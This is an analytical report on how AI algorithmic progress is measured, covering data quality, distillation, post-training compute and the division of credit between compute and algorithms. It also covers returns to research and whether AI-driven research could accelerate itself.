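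Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data explains a large part of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. His main example compares Meta's Llama 2 with Alibaba's later Qwen3. By his account, the two have almost the same architecture and training setup, yet Llama 2 would need many orders of magnitude more compute to match Qwen3, even with unlimited text of the kind it was trained on. Llama 2's training data was mostly lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3's also included vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, which its developers designed to improve its benchmark results.

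Epoch AI finds the argument plausible partly because the designs of GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 don't seem different enough to account for progress of 10x a year. The models appeared almost six years apart, so that rate would make DeepSeek-V3's methods about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's.

Millidge also points to spending. Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell human-labelled data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, and he believes most of it came from large AI developers. Developers also pay for training environments, such as replicas of the Amazon and Airbnb websites where a model can practise tasks. He thinks this spending may be growing 3x to 4x a year, about as fast as spending on compute, though he says he doesn't have the data to claim this. Better spending data would help to establish x, the growth of the input, but would be little help in establishing m, its effect on the score.

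Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, makes a related argument in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He doubts that models learn much more from each example than they used to, and thinks developers have improved them mainly by widening the range of examples. He cites Epoch AI's finding that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Competitors can collect a model's answers through its public interface but can't copy its training tricks that way, so Patel infers that they would take longer to catch up if the tricks were the main source of progress. The inference is fairly weak, because training tricks can also spread quickly through publications and staff who change employers.

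### Old and new recipes on old and new text

Millidge admits that he offers no detailed evidence, and he proposes an experiment to settle the question, which is to train old and new types of model on both old and new text, using the same compute. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment of this kind. The researchers chose one public model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the collections from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. They trained models on combinations of recipe and collection with up to 10^19 FLOP and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

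At 10^19 FLOP, the newer text gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0x (1.51x a year), and the newer recipe gave 3.7x (1.24x a year). The gain from text probably reflects its quality rather than its quantity, because a model with this much compute trains on about 6 billion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter, and even OpenWebText contains about 9 billion.

Multiplying the two gains gives 44x, but changing the recipe and the text together gave only about 15x over the six years (1.57x a year). The gains therefore overlap when expressed in compute, even though the researchers found that separate effects of recipe and text explained 88% of the variation in scores.

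The experiment supports Millidge's claim that data contributed more than model design, at least for small models. However, its combined rate of 1.57x is far below the 3x that Ho and colleagues found, so better public text alone does not explain the fast estimates. The researchers did not test synthetic text or examples written by experts, which are central to Millidge's argument. Most of their datasets are different selections from the same web crawl.

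The result may also change with scale. Carefully selected text helps a small model because its capacity is limited, but a large model would soon use up the best text and have to repeat it. Many newer recipes mainly keep very large training runs stable, which helps little at 10^19 FLOP. Both effects would make data contribute less, relative to model design, at the frontier than in this experiment.

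The value of a text collection also depends on the test. The Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers, code and patents, did worse than the older OpenWebText. The researchers think this is because the benchmarks mostly consist of multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, and patents and code help little with those. Developers who choose text that resembles the benchmarks should therefore gain more on those benchmarks than on the loss for Wikipedia articles. Better data probably accounts for more of the progress estimated from capability scores than of the progress estimated from loss.

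Epoch AI agrees that better data matters a great deal but isn't convinced that it accounts for the measured progress, because some studies try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still find very fast progress. Ho and colleagues' 2025 estimate, for example, was about 6x a year without distilled models and 5x when they and a fourth model family were included. If distillation were the main source of measured progress, excluding distilled models should have lowered the rate.

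Excluding distilled models relies on what developers disclose, so some may remain in the data. Models that benefited from better filtering, expert-written examples or practice environments also remain. The comparison is therefore evidence against distillation as the main explanation, but not against Millidge's broader claim about data.

### Compute borrowed from a teacher model

A distilled model, called the "student", learns to imitate a larger model, called the "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, learned from Google's language model BERT. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97% of BERT's performance with 40% fewer parameters and took 3% as much compute to train.

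The gain from distillation depends on how much of the teacher's training compute the analyst counts as part of the student's. The table treats 97% of the performance as equal performance.

| Share of the teacher's compute charged to the student | Student's total, relative to the teacher | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 33x |
| One-hundredth, for a teacher with 100 students | 4% | 25x |
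| One-tenth, for a teacher with 10 students | 13% | about 8x |
| All of it | 103% | about 1x |

Treating 97% of the performance as equal overstates every gain in the table. If a smaller version of BERT could have reached 97% with half the compute, the gain in the first row would be 17x instead of 33x.

A company that wants to match an existing model can reasonably ignore the teacher's compute, because somebody else has already trained the teacher. A developer trying to reach a new level of capability has no teacher at that level, so the full compute is the relevant figure. Epoch AI similarly argues, in terms of effective compute, that if the largest model so far took 10^25 FLOP, distillation can reduce the compute needed to reproduce its capabilities but does not let a developer reach higher capabilities with the same 10^25 FLOP. A saving from distillation therefore doesn't convert into extra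 performance at the frontier, as it would in the simple picture of two parallel lines.

Distillation raises the estimated yearly rate only if later models benefit from it more than earlier ones. Suppose a fixed-level comparison starts with an ordinary model and ends two years later with a student model that needed 33 times less training compute because it learned from a teacher. Ignoring the teacher would make true progress of 3.5x a year look like about 20x. Estimates of catch-up progress are especially prone to this error, because followers can train on the leaders' output. Epoch AI expects distillation to matter less for frontier models, although it sees some chance that OpenAI partly distilled its reasoning model o3 from GPT-4.5.

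Synthetic data raises the same problem and also takes compute to produce. A developer has to train a model to generate the text, run that model, and then train the new model on the output. Analysts usually count only the last step. Generating a token takes roughly 2 operations per parameter of the generating model, and training on it takes roughly 6 per parameter of the new model.

For example, suppose a model with 70 billion parameters generates a trillion tokens to train a model with 7 billion. Generating the text takes 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, and the training takes only 4.2 × 10^22. The usual count therefore leaves out about three-quarters of the compute, even before adding any share of the compute that trained the larger model. If ten new models use the same text, each one's share of the compute for generating it falls to 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP. If the developer checks the text and keeps only a tenth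 of it, producing the trillion tokens takes ten times as much compute.

### Post-training and compute spent on answers

Pre-training is the initial stage, in which a model learns to predict text. In later stages, together called post-training, developers teach it to follow instructions, use tools or solve problems. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in 2024, learn partly by reinforcement learning, in which they attempt problems many times and training reinforces the successful attempts. They also write out long reasoning before each answer, which uses more compute per question.

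Benchmark scores reflect all of this, but the compute estimates behind most studies cover mainly pre-training. Epoch AI found too little public data on post-training compute to estimate how fast it grows. The main estimate it knows of for yearly progress in post-training is 3x, an informal figure that Anthropic gave in its Responsible Scaling Policy without explaining how it got it.

In 2023, Davidson and colleagues provided early estimates for individual techniques. They measured each technique's compute-equivalent gain in terms of pre-training compute and separately listed the resources the technique itself required.

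| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Compute per answer, relative to before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to reason step by step | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10x |
| Generating 100 solutions and submitting the one a second model rates highest | over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | about 0.05% | 200x |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | about 5 on science benchmarks, over 67 in mathematics | about 10% | 1x |
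| The same, then choosing the most common of many answers | over 6 on two science benchmarks, over 2,000 on two in mathematics | about 10% | over 16x in science, over 64x in mathematics |
| Fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's explanations | about 10 on a range of benchmarks | about 2.5% | 1x |

The second and fourth techniques depend heavily on extra compute for each answer. Someone who recorded only the training compute for these techniques would attribute nearly all of their gain to better algorithms. The compute counted for the last technique includes the small model's fine-tuning but not the larger model's training, so part of the gain comes from borrowed compute.

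Reasoning models get extra training and use extra compute for each answer. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Anson Ho and Arden Berg (2025) estimated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this type of reasoning, would have needed on the order of 10x more pre-training compute to match o1 on three tests of science and mathematics. This figure does not deduct the compute that o1 used for reinforcement learning or for its longer answers. Ho and Berg suggest that roughly half of the benefit came from the additional training. If that means half on a log scale, training accounts for a gain of about 3x, and the other 3x requires extra compute for every question.

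The first gains from reinforcement learning were cheap. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* cites an estimate of about $1 million for that stage of DeepSeek's R1, when leading developers often spent tens of millions on pre-training a single model. A study could reasonably credit most of such a gain to a new method. But developers then scaled the method up. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimates that compute for reasoning training grew about 10x between o1 and o3. At that pace, reasoning compute would catch up with the total training compute of the largest models within perhaps a year, and its growth would then have to slow to the rate for total training compute, about 4x a year. Any improvement from this growth comes from a larger input, but a study that counts only pre-training compute would attribute it to algorithms.

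Adding the missing operations to the total would correct only part of the error. If reasoning training grows from 1% of pre-training compute to 100%, total compute roughly doubles, so including it roughly halves the apparent efficiency gain over that period. Simple addition treats post-training and pre-training operations as equally valuable, but early reasoning models gained far more from each additional operation than the usual compute slope would predict. A good estimate would give post-training compute its own weight, but nobody has published enough data to fit one.

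Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on scaling post-training on a smaller model. Compute growth, g, is therefore negative between these two models, and the formula a = P/k − g gives a rate higher than P/k. This estimate of software progress includes the whole improvement plus the reduction in compute.

### Pre-training progress at OpenAI

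In November 2026, OpenAI published evidence that helps separate pre-training from other sources of progress. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, released the log-perplexity, or loss, of its models since GPT-3.5. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that OpenAI measured this loss on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it kept out of training.

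By OpenAI's figures, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and the company's recent models score below 0.8. Most of the later improvement came in 2026. In his AI newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 differs little on the chart from GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, apart from the larger GPT-4.5.

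Capabilities rose a good deal over the same period, and Epoch AI describes the benchmark improvements from GPT-4 to GPT-5 as dramatic. Its capabilities index gives o1 a score of 142.7 in December 2024 and GPT-5 a score of 150.0 in August 2025. At the slope of 6.5 points per log point that Cunningham and colleagues use, this gain is equivalent to about three times as much effective compute in less than eight months. If prediction error hardly changed, most of the gain probably came from inputs that the error does not measure. OpenAI notes that reasoning step by step greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity.

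Pre-training methods may still have improved while perplexity stayed flat, because OpenAI may have needed less compute to reach the same score. If OpenAI reached GPT-4's perplexity with a tenth of the compute three years later, for example, its pre-training became about 2.2x as efficient each year. Checking this requires each model's training compute as well as its perplexity.

The flat stretch might also be partly an artefact of a change in tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. OpenAI changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokens covered 5% more code on average, a model that predicted the code as well as GPT-4 would score about 0.96 instead of 0.91. A constant score would then mean the model had improved by about 5%. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggests that developers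 may need to report the error per byte of text, which allows comparisons between tokenisers. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base, which scored 0.819, uses the same tokeniser and test text as OpenAI's models, so those scores are comparable.

Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out data. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about trends in AI, worries that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible. The choice of text also matters, because a model trained on more code should predict company code better even if it is no better at anything else. OpenAI acknowledges that how well GPT-2 and GPT-3 predict code is a poor guide to their general abilities because of their training data.

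The fall in loss in 2026 also does not translate directly into a rate of algorithmic progress. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, so research and compute grew together. OpenAI also does not know the irreducible loss of its test text, which affects how much compute the fall is worth. As an illustration, using the exponent of 0.178 from Besiroglu and colleagues' fit, which describes a different kind of text, a fall from 0.91 to 0.80 would be worth about 6x the compute if the irreducible loss were 0.5, and about 65x if it were 0.7.

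## Dividing the credit between compute, data and algorithms

Many studies report both how fast algorithms improved and what share of AI's improvement came from them. The share also depends on how fast compute and data grew. If algorithmic progress is 3x a year and compute doubles every year, algorithms account for 61% of the growth in effective compute, measured in log points. With the same algorithmic progress, their share is 42% if compute grows 4.5x a year and 32% if it grows 10x.

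Algorithms' share of the credit can fall even if algorithmic progress isn't slowing. Ho and colleagues found in 2024 that algorithms contributed a smaller share of the improvement in later language models. They think this was mainly because developers began to spend much more on compute. When they let the rate of algorithmic progress change once, trying each year from 2016 to 2020 as the turning point, their central estimate of the rate was higher after the change every time, though usually only slightly.

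### Shares from growth rates

The simplest way to calculate the share uses only the two growth rates. With a for algorithmic progress and g for compute growth, both in log points,

share of algorithms = a/(a + g).

Replacing a with P/k − g, where P is the yearly rise in a capability score and k is the compute slope, gives

share of algorithms = 1 − k × g/P.

The slope enters the calculation of a share only once, because a share requires Solow's subtraction but not the second step of converting the leftover improvement into compute. A share is therefore less sensitive to the slope than the rate is. The table uses the same figures as the earlier calculation for the benchmark index, with the score rising 0.55 units a year and compute growing 4.5x.

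| Compute slope | Algorithmic progress | Share of algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 22x a year | 67% |
| 0.168 | 5.9x a year | 54% |
| 0.22 | 2.7x a year | 40% |

The rate varies eightfold, while the share varies by less than a factor of two. Even so, the choice of slope determines whether algorithms or compute contributed more.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) applies the subtraction to the time people take to do consulting, data analysis and management tasks with AI assistance. The researchers attribute about 56% of the reduction in time to training compute and the other 44% to algorithmic progress. That 44% also includes users getting better at working with AI, which would not count as algorithmic progress in a study of training.

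Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, needed a share to estimate how fast AI systems' time horizons would lengthen through software improvements alone. The main estimate combines Whitfill and colleagues' rate of 1.27 log points a year with compute growth of 4.5x, or 1.50 log points:

1.27/(1.27 + 1.50) = 0.46.

Software's share ranges from 0.31 to 0.71 across the confidence interval for the rate. As a check, Tadepalli calculates a share of 0.52 from the benchmark index, where software added 0.30 units a year and compute added 0.27. The share is 0.40 if Ho and colleagues' 2024 rate for pre-training efficiency is used instead.

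Tadepalli multiplies the share of 0.46 by the growth in time horizons since 2023, 1.93 log points a year. Whitfill and colleagues' rate comes from a longer period in which horizons grew more slowly. With their slope of 0.454, growth of 1.93 would require effective compute to grow 4.25 log points a year. If training compute still supplied 1.50 of those log points, algorithms' share would be 65%. That is within Tadepalli's range, but it shows that the share and the growth it divides should come from the same period.

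### When the order matters

Dividing growth rates works if the contributions of compute and algorithms are additive. On many measures of performance they aren't, because each factor's contribution depends on what has already changed. Suppose a model's accuracy varies as follows.

| | Old algorithms | Better algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Original compute | 50% | 60% |
| More compute | 70% | 90% |

The total gain is 40 points. If the developer improves the algorithms first, the better algorithms add 10 points and compute then adds 30. If the developer adds compute first, each factor adds 20 points. The Shapley value averages each factor's contribution over both orders, which gives algorithms 15 points (37.5% of the gain) and compute 25 (62.5%). With three factors, there are six orders to average.

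Better algorithms alone add 10 points, and more compute alone adds 20. The other 10 points appear only when the two changes are combined, and the Shapley value splits them equally. The shares therefore add up to the total, but the equal split is a convention, not something a researcher could measure.

The result also depends on how the analyst groups the inputs into factors. Suppose the extra compute consists of a larger model and more text, and neither helps without the other. An analyst who treats them as two factors divides the joint 10 points three ways, so algorithms get 13.3 points instead of 15. Their share falls from 37.5% to 33%, even though the accuracies in the example haven't changed.

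### Published shares and the models they compare

Erdil and Besiroglu used Shapley values to divide the credit for improvement in image recognition, based on the accuracy their fitted formula predicts. They conclude that algorithms and compute have been roughly equally important, but the shares vary widely depending on which two models are compared.

| Models compared | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
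|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 | 71% | 29% | no change |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 to ViT-e | 34% | 41% | 25% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Algorithms have the largest share of the credit in comparisons between early networks, which all trained on the same number of images. Later networks such as BiT-L and ViT-e trained on far more images. When Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the calculation in log-odds, the share of algorithms changed by less than 1.5 percentage points for every pair.

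Algorithms get more than half of the credit in only two pairs, AlexNet to ResNet-50 and AlexNet to ResNeXt-101, and these shares need some caution because the published error reductions are inconsistent. The study gives a reduction of 24.2 points from AlexNet to BiT-L and 10.4 from ResNet-50 to BiT-L. That leaves 13.8 points from AlexNet to ResNet-50, but the study gives 23.7. The figure for AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 has the same problem.

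Ho and colleagues found in 2024 that larger models and more data accounted for 60% to 95% of the improvement in language models, and algorithms for 5% to 40%. The table shows some of the comparisons behind these ranges. The recurrent neural network (RNN) is the forerunner of the LSTM.

| Models compared | Algorithms | Model size | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 41% | 13% | 47% |
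| RNN (2012) to Gopher (2021) | 22% | 48% | 30% |
| LSTM (2016) to GPT-2 (2019) | 13% | 66% | 21% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-2 (2019) | 5% | 49% | 46% |

The low figure for GPT-2 is partly due to the choice of models. In Ho and colleagues' formula, algorithms improve only with the date, so their share of the credit depends on how far apart in time the two models are. GPT-2 appeared only about a year after the transformer it is compared with. If algorithms improve 3x a year and the later model uses 100 times as much compute, the growth-rate share of algorithms is 19% for models one year apart and 54% for models five years apart. The formula also doesn't account for one developer's methods being unusually good for their date. The 5% is therefore weak evidence about how much OpenAI's own methods contributed to GPT-2.

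Ho and colleagues' average trends give algorithms a higher share of the credit than most of their pairs of models do. They estimate that between 2014 and 2023 algorithms improved efficiency about 22,000-fold while compute grew about a million-fold, so algorithms account for 42% of the combined growth in log points. This calculation uses the average growth of compute, whereas the Shapley shares divide the fall in particular models' predicted perplexity.

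A single regression can give opposite answers depending on which models are compared. Mertens and colleagues compared the best model at the start and end of their data, then did the same for the smallest model from a major developer that scored at least 15% on MMLU-Pro. The table shows how much each factor changed the score in log-odds. The first column doesn't add up exactly because of rounding.

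| Factor | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model above 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Progress shared by all developers | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| The developer's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Differences between individual models | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Compute accounts for more than 100% of the improvement in the best models, whose training compute grew almost 5,000-fold. Among the small models, compute fell 50-fold and better methods made up for it. Shared progress contributes 0.7 in both columns because the regression has only one rate of shared progress. That is 28% of the improvement in the best models, but seven times the improvement in the small ones. A share has no useful meaning when performance is held fixed, because there is almost no improvement to divide.

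Mertens and colleagues also report Shapley shares, but these divide the differences in score among all 809 models, not the improvement over time. Compute explains 32% of these differences, and shared progress explains only 3% to 10%, depending on the models included. Release date could explain little of the difference between models because they all appeared within two and a half years and varied enormously in compute, so the small share for shared progress doesn't mean that algorithms improved slowly.

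### Gains that need both the method and the compute

Credit for scale-dependent improvements is the hardest to divide, because much of their value appears only when developers also use more compute. The transformer is the clearest example. At 10^15 FLOP, an LSTM would need 7.9 times as much compute to match a transformer. Extending Gundlach and colleagues' curves to 10^23 FLOP gives a factor of about 10,000.

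Suppose a developer moves from an LSTM trained with 10^15 FLOP to a transformer trained with 10^23. Compute grows by a factor of 10^8, and at the larger scale the transformer provides a further gain of 10,000x. The total improvement is therefore 10^12, measured in the compute an LSTM would need. If the switch to the transformer is counted before the increase in compute, it accounts for only 7.9x, or 7% of the improvement in log points. If it is counted after, it accounts for the full 10,000x, or 33%. The Shapley share, which averages the two orderings, is 20%.

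About a quarter of the total improvement exists only because the developer made both changes. The transformer would have been worth much less on a small budget, and the extra compute would have been worth less without the transformer. More accurate measurements would give a better estimate of this joint gain, but they would not determine how to divide the credit for it between the transformer and the extra compute.

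The same choice affects the share of credit that algorithms get across the whole field. Gundlach and colleagues first estimated the total efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 at 6,930x, then revised it to 3,360x. They estimated that compute for notable models grew 4.1x a year. If algorithms are credited with the total gain, their share is about 36% using the first figure and 34% using the revised one. If they are credited only with the 2.6x that doesn't depend on scale, it is about 6%. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction, most of the gain still came from the two main scale-dependent changes, the switch to the transformer and the rebalancing of model size and data.

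### If compute stopped growing

A share of the credit can support a claim about the past, such as "compute contributed more than algorithms to the improvement between these two models", provided the result holds for other reasonable slopes and orders. It does not predict what would happen without one of the factors.

In the accuracy example, algorithms have a Shapley share of 37.5%. But if compute had stayed at its original level, better algorithms would have added only 10 of the 40 points, or 25% of the gain. The gain would have been 20 points smaller without better algorithms and 30 points smaller without more compute. These reductions add up to 50 points, more than the total gain, because both include the 10 points that required better algorithms and more compute together.

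A share can also mislead when used as a forecast, because developers need compute to test new methods, so slower growth in compute could slow algorithmic progress too. Tadepalli's share of 0.46 leaves 54% for compute, which implies that halving the growth of training compute would slow the growth of time horizons by 27%. Whitfill and colleagues assume instead that the compute available for experiments drives algorithmic progress. In their model, halving the growth of all research and training compute eventually halves the growth of time horizons. Adding the growth of research staff to the model only reduces the slowdown from 50% to about 45%.

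Whitfill and colleagues estimate that if compute growth slows from about 2028, as OpenAI projects, AI systems would reach a time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. That delay depends on their assumption about experiments, which also rules out AI systems speeding up research without more compute. Tadepalli's model allows for such a speedup but leaves out the compute needed for experiments. The historical share is compatible with both models, so choosing between them requires evidence on how algorithmic progress responds to researchers and experimental compute.

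## Weighting researchers and compute as inputs to algorithmic research

Economists measure how algorithmic progress responds to research using the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency grows by 1.10 log points a year (a factor of 3) and effort grows by 0.55 log points, the return is 2, so efficiency quadruples each time effort doubles.

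Research effort includes researchers, experimental compute and, increasingly, the work of AI systems, which need their own compute to run. An analyst has to weight these inputs to combine them, so the return to research effort depends on one set of weights in its numerator and another in its denominator.

### Why the threshold is one

The return comes from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it as

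growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × R^λ,

where A is algorithmic efficiency, R is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress at a given moment. It is below one if researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder further gains become as efficiency rises. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, the two effects balance, so λ times the growth of R equals β times the growth of A. The return to research is therefore λ/β.

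If AI systems can do everything human researchers do, R rises in proportion to A, because a developer with a fixed stock of chips can run twice as many of these systems when its software becomes twice as efficient. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). Each gain in efficiency therefore raises the growth rate, even without more chips or people, if the return is above one (λ > β), and lowers it if the return is below one.

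This argument assumes that AI researchers are the only input. It also switches between two kinds of efficiency. The number of AI researchers depends on the compute needed to run a model, but most estimates of algorithmic progress measure the compute needed to train one. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) note that training efficiency can be used in this argument only if the effective number of AI researchers rises in proportion to training compute.

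### Spending shares as weights

When Cunningham and colleagues weight each input by its share of research spending, they assume that a developer chooses the cheapest mix of inputs for a given amount of research effort. The last dollar spent on each input must then add the same amount of effort, because otherwise the developer could get more effort for the same money by moving a dollar from one input to another.

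Suppose a developer spends $200 million on experimental compute and $100 million on researchers. Adding 1% more compute costs $2 million and adding 1% more researchers costs $1 million, so the extra compute must add twice as much effort. With constant returns to scale the weights add up to one, which makes them two-thirds and one-third, the same as the spending shares. The growth of effort is then the average growth of the inputs, weighted by spending:

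growth of R = S_L × g_L + S_E × g_E + S_K × g_K.

Here L stands for human researchers, E for experimental compute and K for the inference compute that runs AI researchers. Each S is a share of research spending and each g is a growth rate.

Assuming constant returns to scale is harmless, because research effort has no natural unit and λ absorbs any difference in returns. The assumption about costs is more doubtful. If a developer misjudges how much compute contributes to research, its spending shares reflect that mistaken belief rather than the true weights. If it wants more chips than it can buy, an extra dollar spent on chips would add more research effort than an extra dollar spent on salaries, so compute's share of spending understates its weight.

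An analyst can also take the growth in total research spending and subtract the growth in input prices. But as Cunningham and colleagues point out, no existing price index suits AI research, where compute gets cheaper quickly and wages don't. For example, if spending triples in a year while compute prices fall 30% and wages rise 10%, a developer that spends two-thirds of its budget on compute has increased its research effort by about 1.3 log points, while its spending has grown by 1.1.

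Dividing the two growth rates gives λ/β only if algorithmic progress is steady. When effort starts to grow faster, progress takes time to catch up, and the ratio is too low until it does. The usual calculation may have this problem, because the 3x rate describes language models from 2012 to 2023, while most of the figures for staff and compute describe the years since late 2022, when the release of ChatGPT set off rapid hiring. If effort grew more slowly before then, the true return is higher than the ratio.

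The spending shares are also poorly known. Ho and Whitfill start from OpenAI's 2024 budget, which had $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, a compute share of 59%. The share rises to about 75% when they count only research staff and include those staff's equity and a broader set of research costs, and they use 67%. Cunningham and colleagues found no figures for the share spent on inference compute for AI researchers, and no data series for total research spending over time.

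### What to count as effort

Ho and Whitfill estimate that after November 2022, OpenAI's staff grew by 0.85 log points a year and its spending on compute by 1.3. With a weight of two-thirds on compute and one-third on staff, research effort grew by 1.15 log points a year. Tadepalli lists several alternative measures. The table divides two rates of algorithmic progress, 3x and 10x, by each of them. The 3x rate is the estimate for initial training, and 10x is the best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter essay for all stages of training.

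| What counts as research effort | Growth of effort, log points a year | Return at 3x progress | Return at 10x progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and engineering staff across the sector | 0.21 | 5.3 | 11 |
| Software researchers, inferred from a calibrated model | 0.74 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| OpenAI's staff | 0.85 | 1.29 | 2.7 |
| Staff at AI laboratories | 0.88 | 1.25 | 2.6 |
| OpenAI's staff and compute, two-thirds weight on compute | 1.15 | 0.96 | 2.0 |

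If algorithmic efficiency improves 3x a year, adding compute to OpenAI's staff as a research input lowers the return from above one to below one. At 10x a year, every measure gives a return of 2 or more. The exact weight on compute matters much less than whether it is included. Raising the weight from 59% to 75%, the range Ho and Whitfill give, only lowers the return at 3x from 0.98 to 0.93, because staff and compute grew at fairly similar rates. In Cunningham and colleagues' own calculation, staff and compute both triple every year, so their relative weights make no difference and the return at 3x is exactly one.

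Ho and Whitfill's figure for compute is growth in spending, so compute itself would have grown faster if prices fell. If compute became 30% cheaper each year, effort would have grown by about 1.39 log points and the return at 3x would be 0.79.

The sector-wide figure in the first row is extreme because it reflects staff growth of only 23% a year. Growth is this slow because the fast-growing companies are part of a much larger field. Erdil and colleagues explain that in a young field, narrow measures of effort tend to grow faster than broad ones because they start from a lower base, and that it is often unclear which to use. A broad measure is defensible here because the 3x rate comes from models by many developers, and because AI companies borrow ideas from outside. Ho and Whitfill give the example of the residual connection, a transformer component that came from computer vision research.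 But they note that ideas from outside the leading companies may be less useful because they may not work at the largest scale. The sector-wide figure also leaves out compute.

A measure of research effort should at least predict progress better than assuming that effort has no effect. Erdil and colleagues report that many measures fail this test in practice. A ratio of two growth rates cannot reveal this failure, because it gives an estimated return whether or not the effort caused the progress.

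### AI labour and shares that change

Cunningham and colleagues leave AI labour out of their measure of effort growth because they think its share of spending is probably still low. But that share is growing very fast. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

When an input grows that quickly, the result depends heavily on which date's spending share is used. Suppose that inference compute for AI coding grows 100-fold over six months, or 4.6 log points, and that its share of research spending rises steadily from 0.1% to 10%. Both shares are made up because OpenAI's announcement covers only the growth.

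| Share used as the weight | Contribution to the growth of effort, log points | Equivalent rise in effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share at the start, 0.1% | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| Share at the end, 10% | 0.46 | 58% |
| Average of the two, 5% | 0.23 | 26% |
| Average share in each month, added up | 0.10 | 11% |

The last row is a chained index, like the price indexes that statistical offices update regularly. It weights each month's growth by the average of the shares at the start and end of that month. Updating the weights yearly is enough when shares change slowly, but here a single average for the whole six months more than doubles the estimated contribution, because it applies a 5% share to months when the true share was far below 1%. A chained index needs spending figures for every period, and developers don't publish them.

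The share of AI labour also affects whether progress could sustain its own acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues' condition for this multiplies three numbers, and acceleration requires the product to exceed one:

return to research × growth of effort per index point × index points per log point of efficiency.

The last number is the compute slope of 6.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. With a return of one, a one-point rise in the index would have to increase research effort by about 15% for AI progress to be self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the actual increase is 9%, based on reports from Anthropic staff that Claude made them four times as productive and on a 16-point rise in the index between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. They conclude that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining, and they think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate.

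That conclusion depends on the 3x rate. At 10x a year, the return is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below their 9%. The effect of the compute slope also depends on how algorithmic progress is calculated. Cunningham and colleagues take algorithmic progress from one study and the slope from another, so a higher slope makes acceleration look more likely. If they had calculated progress from the same index, as a = P/k − g, multiplying by the slope k would give P − k × g, and a higher slope would make acceleration look less likely.

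They also estimate the effort gained per index point from spending shares. Older estimates imply that a one-point rise in the index makes AI researchers more useful, equivalent to having 15% to 30% more of them. Multiplying this by AI labour's share of research spending gives the gain in total effort. To reach the 15% threshold, AI labour would therefore have to account for at least half of all research spending at the higher estimate, and all of it at the lower one. With a return of 2.1, the required share is between about a quarter and a half.

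Spending on AI labour can also quickly stop producing improvements. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of the small NanoGPT model. The agents found early improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, much sooner than human researchers' progress did. A weight measured while developers spend little on AI labour may therefore be too high once they spend a lot.

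### Whether researchers can replace compute

The elasticity of substitution determines how each input's share of spending changes. It is the percentage by which a developer increases its compute per researcher when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute. If it is above one, the two inputs are substitutes, and the one that becomes relatively more plentiful takes a growing share of spending. If it is below one, they are complements, and the more plentiful input's share shrinks. For example, if compute started with two-thirds of spending and compute per researcher then rose tenfold, compute's share would rise to 89% at an elasticity of 2.58 but fall to 17% at 0.5.

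The elasticity also changes the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out what happens if AI systems replace human researchers while compute stays fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution | What acceleration requires |
|---|---|
| Above one | Return to research above one |
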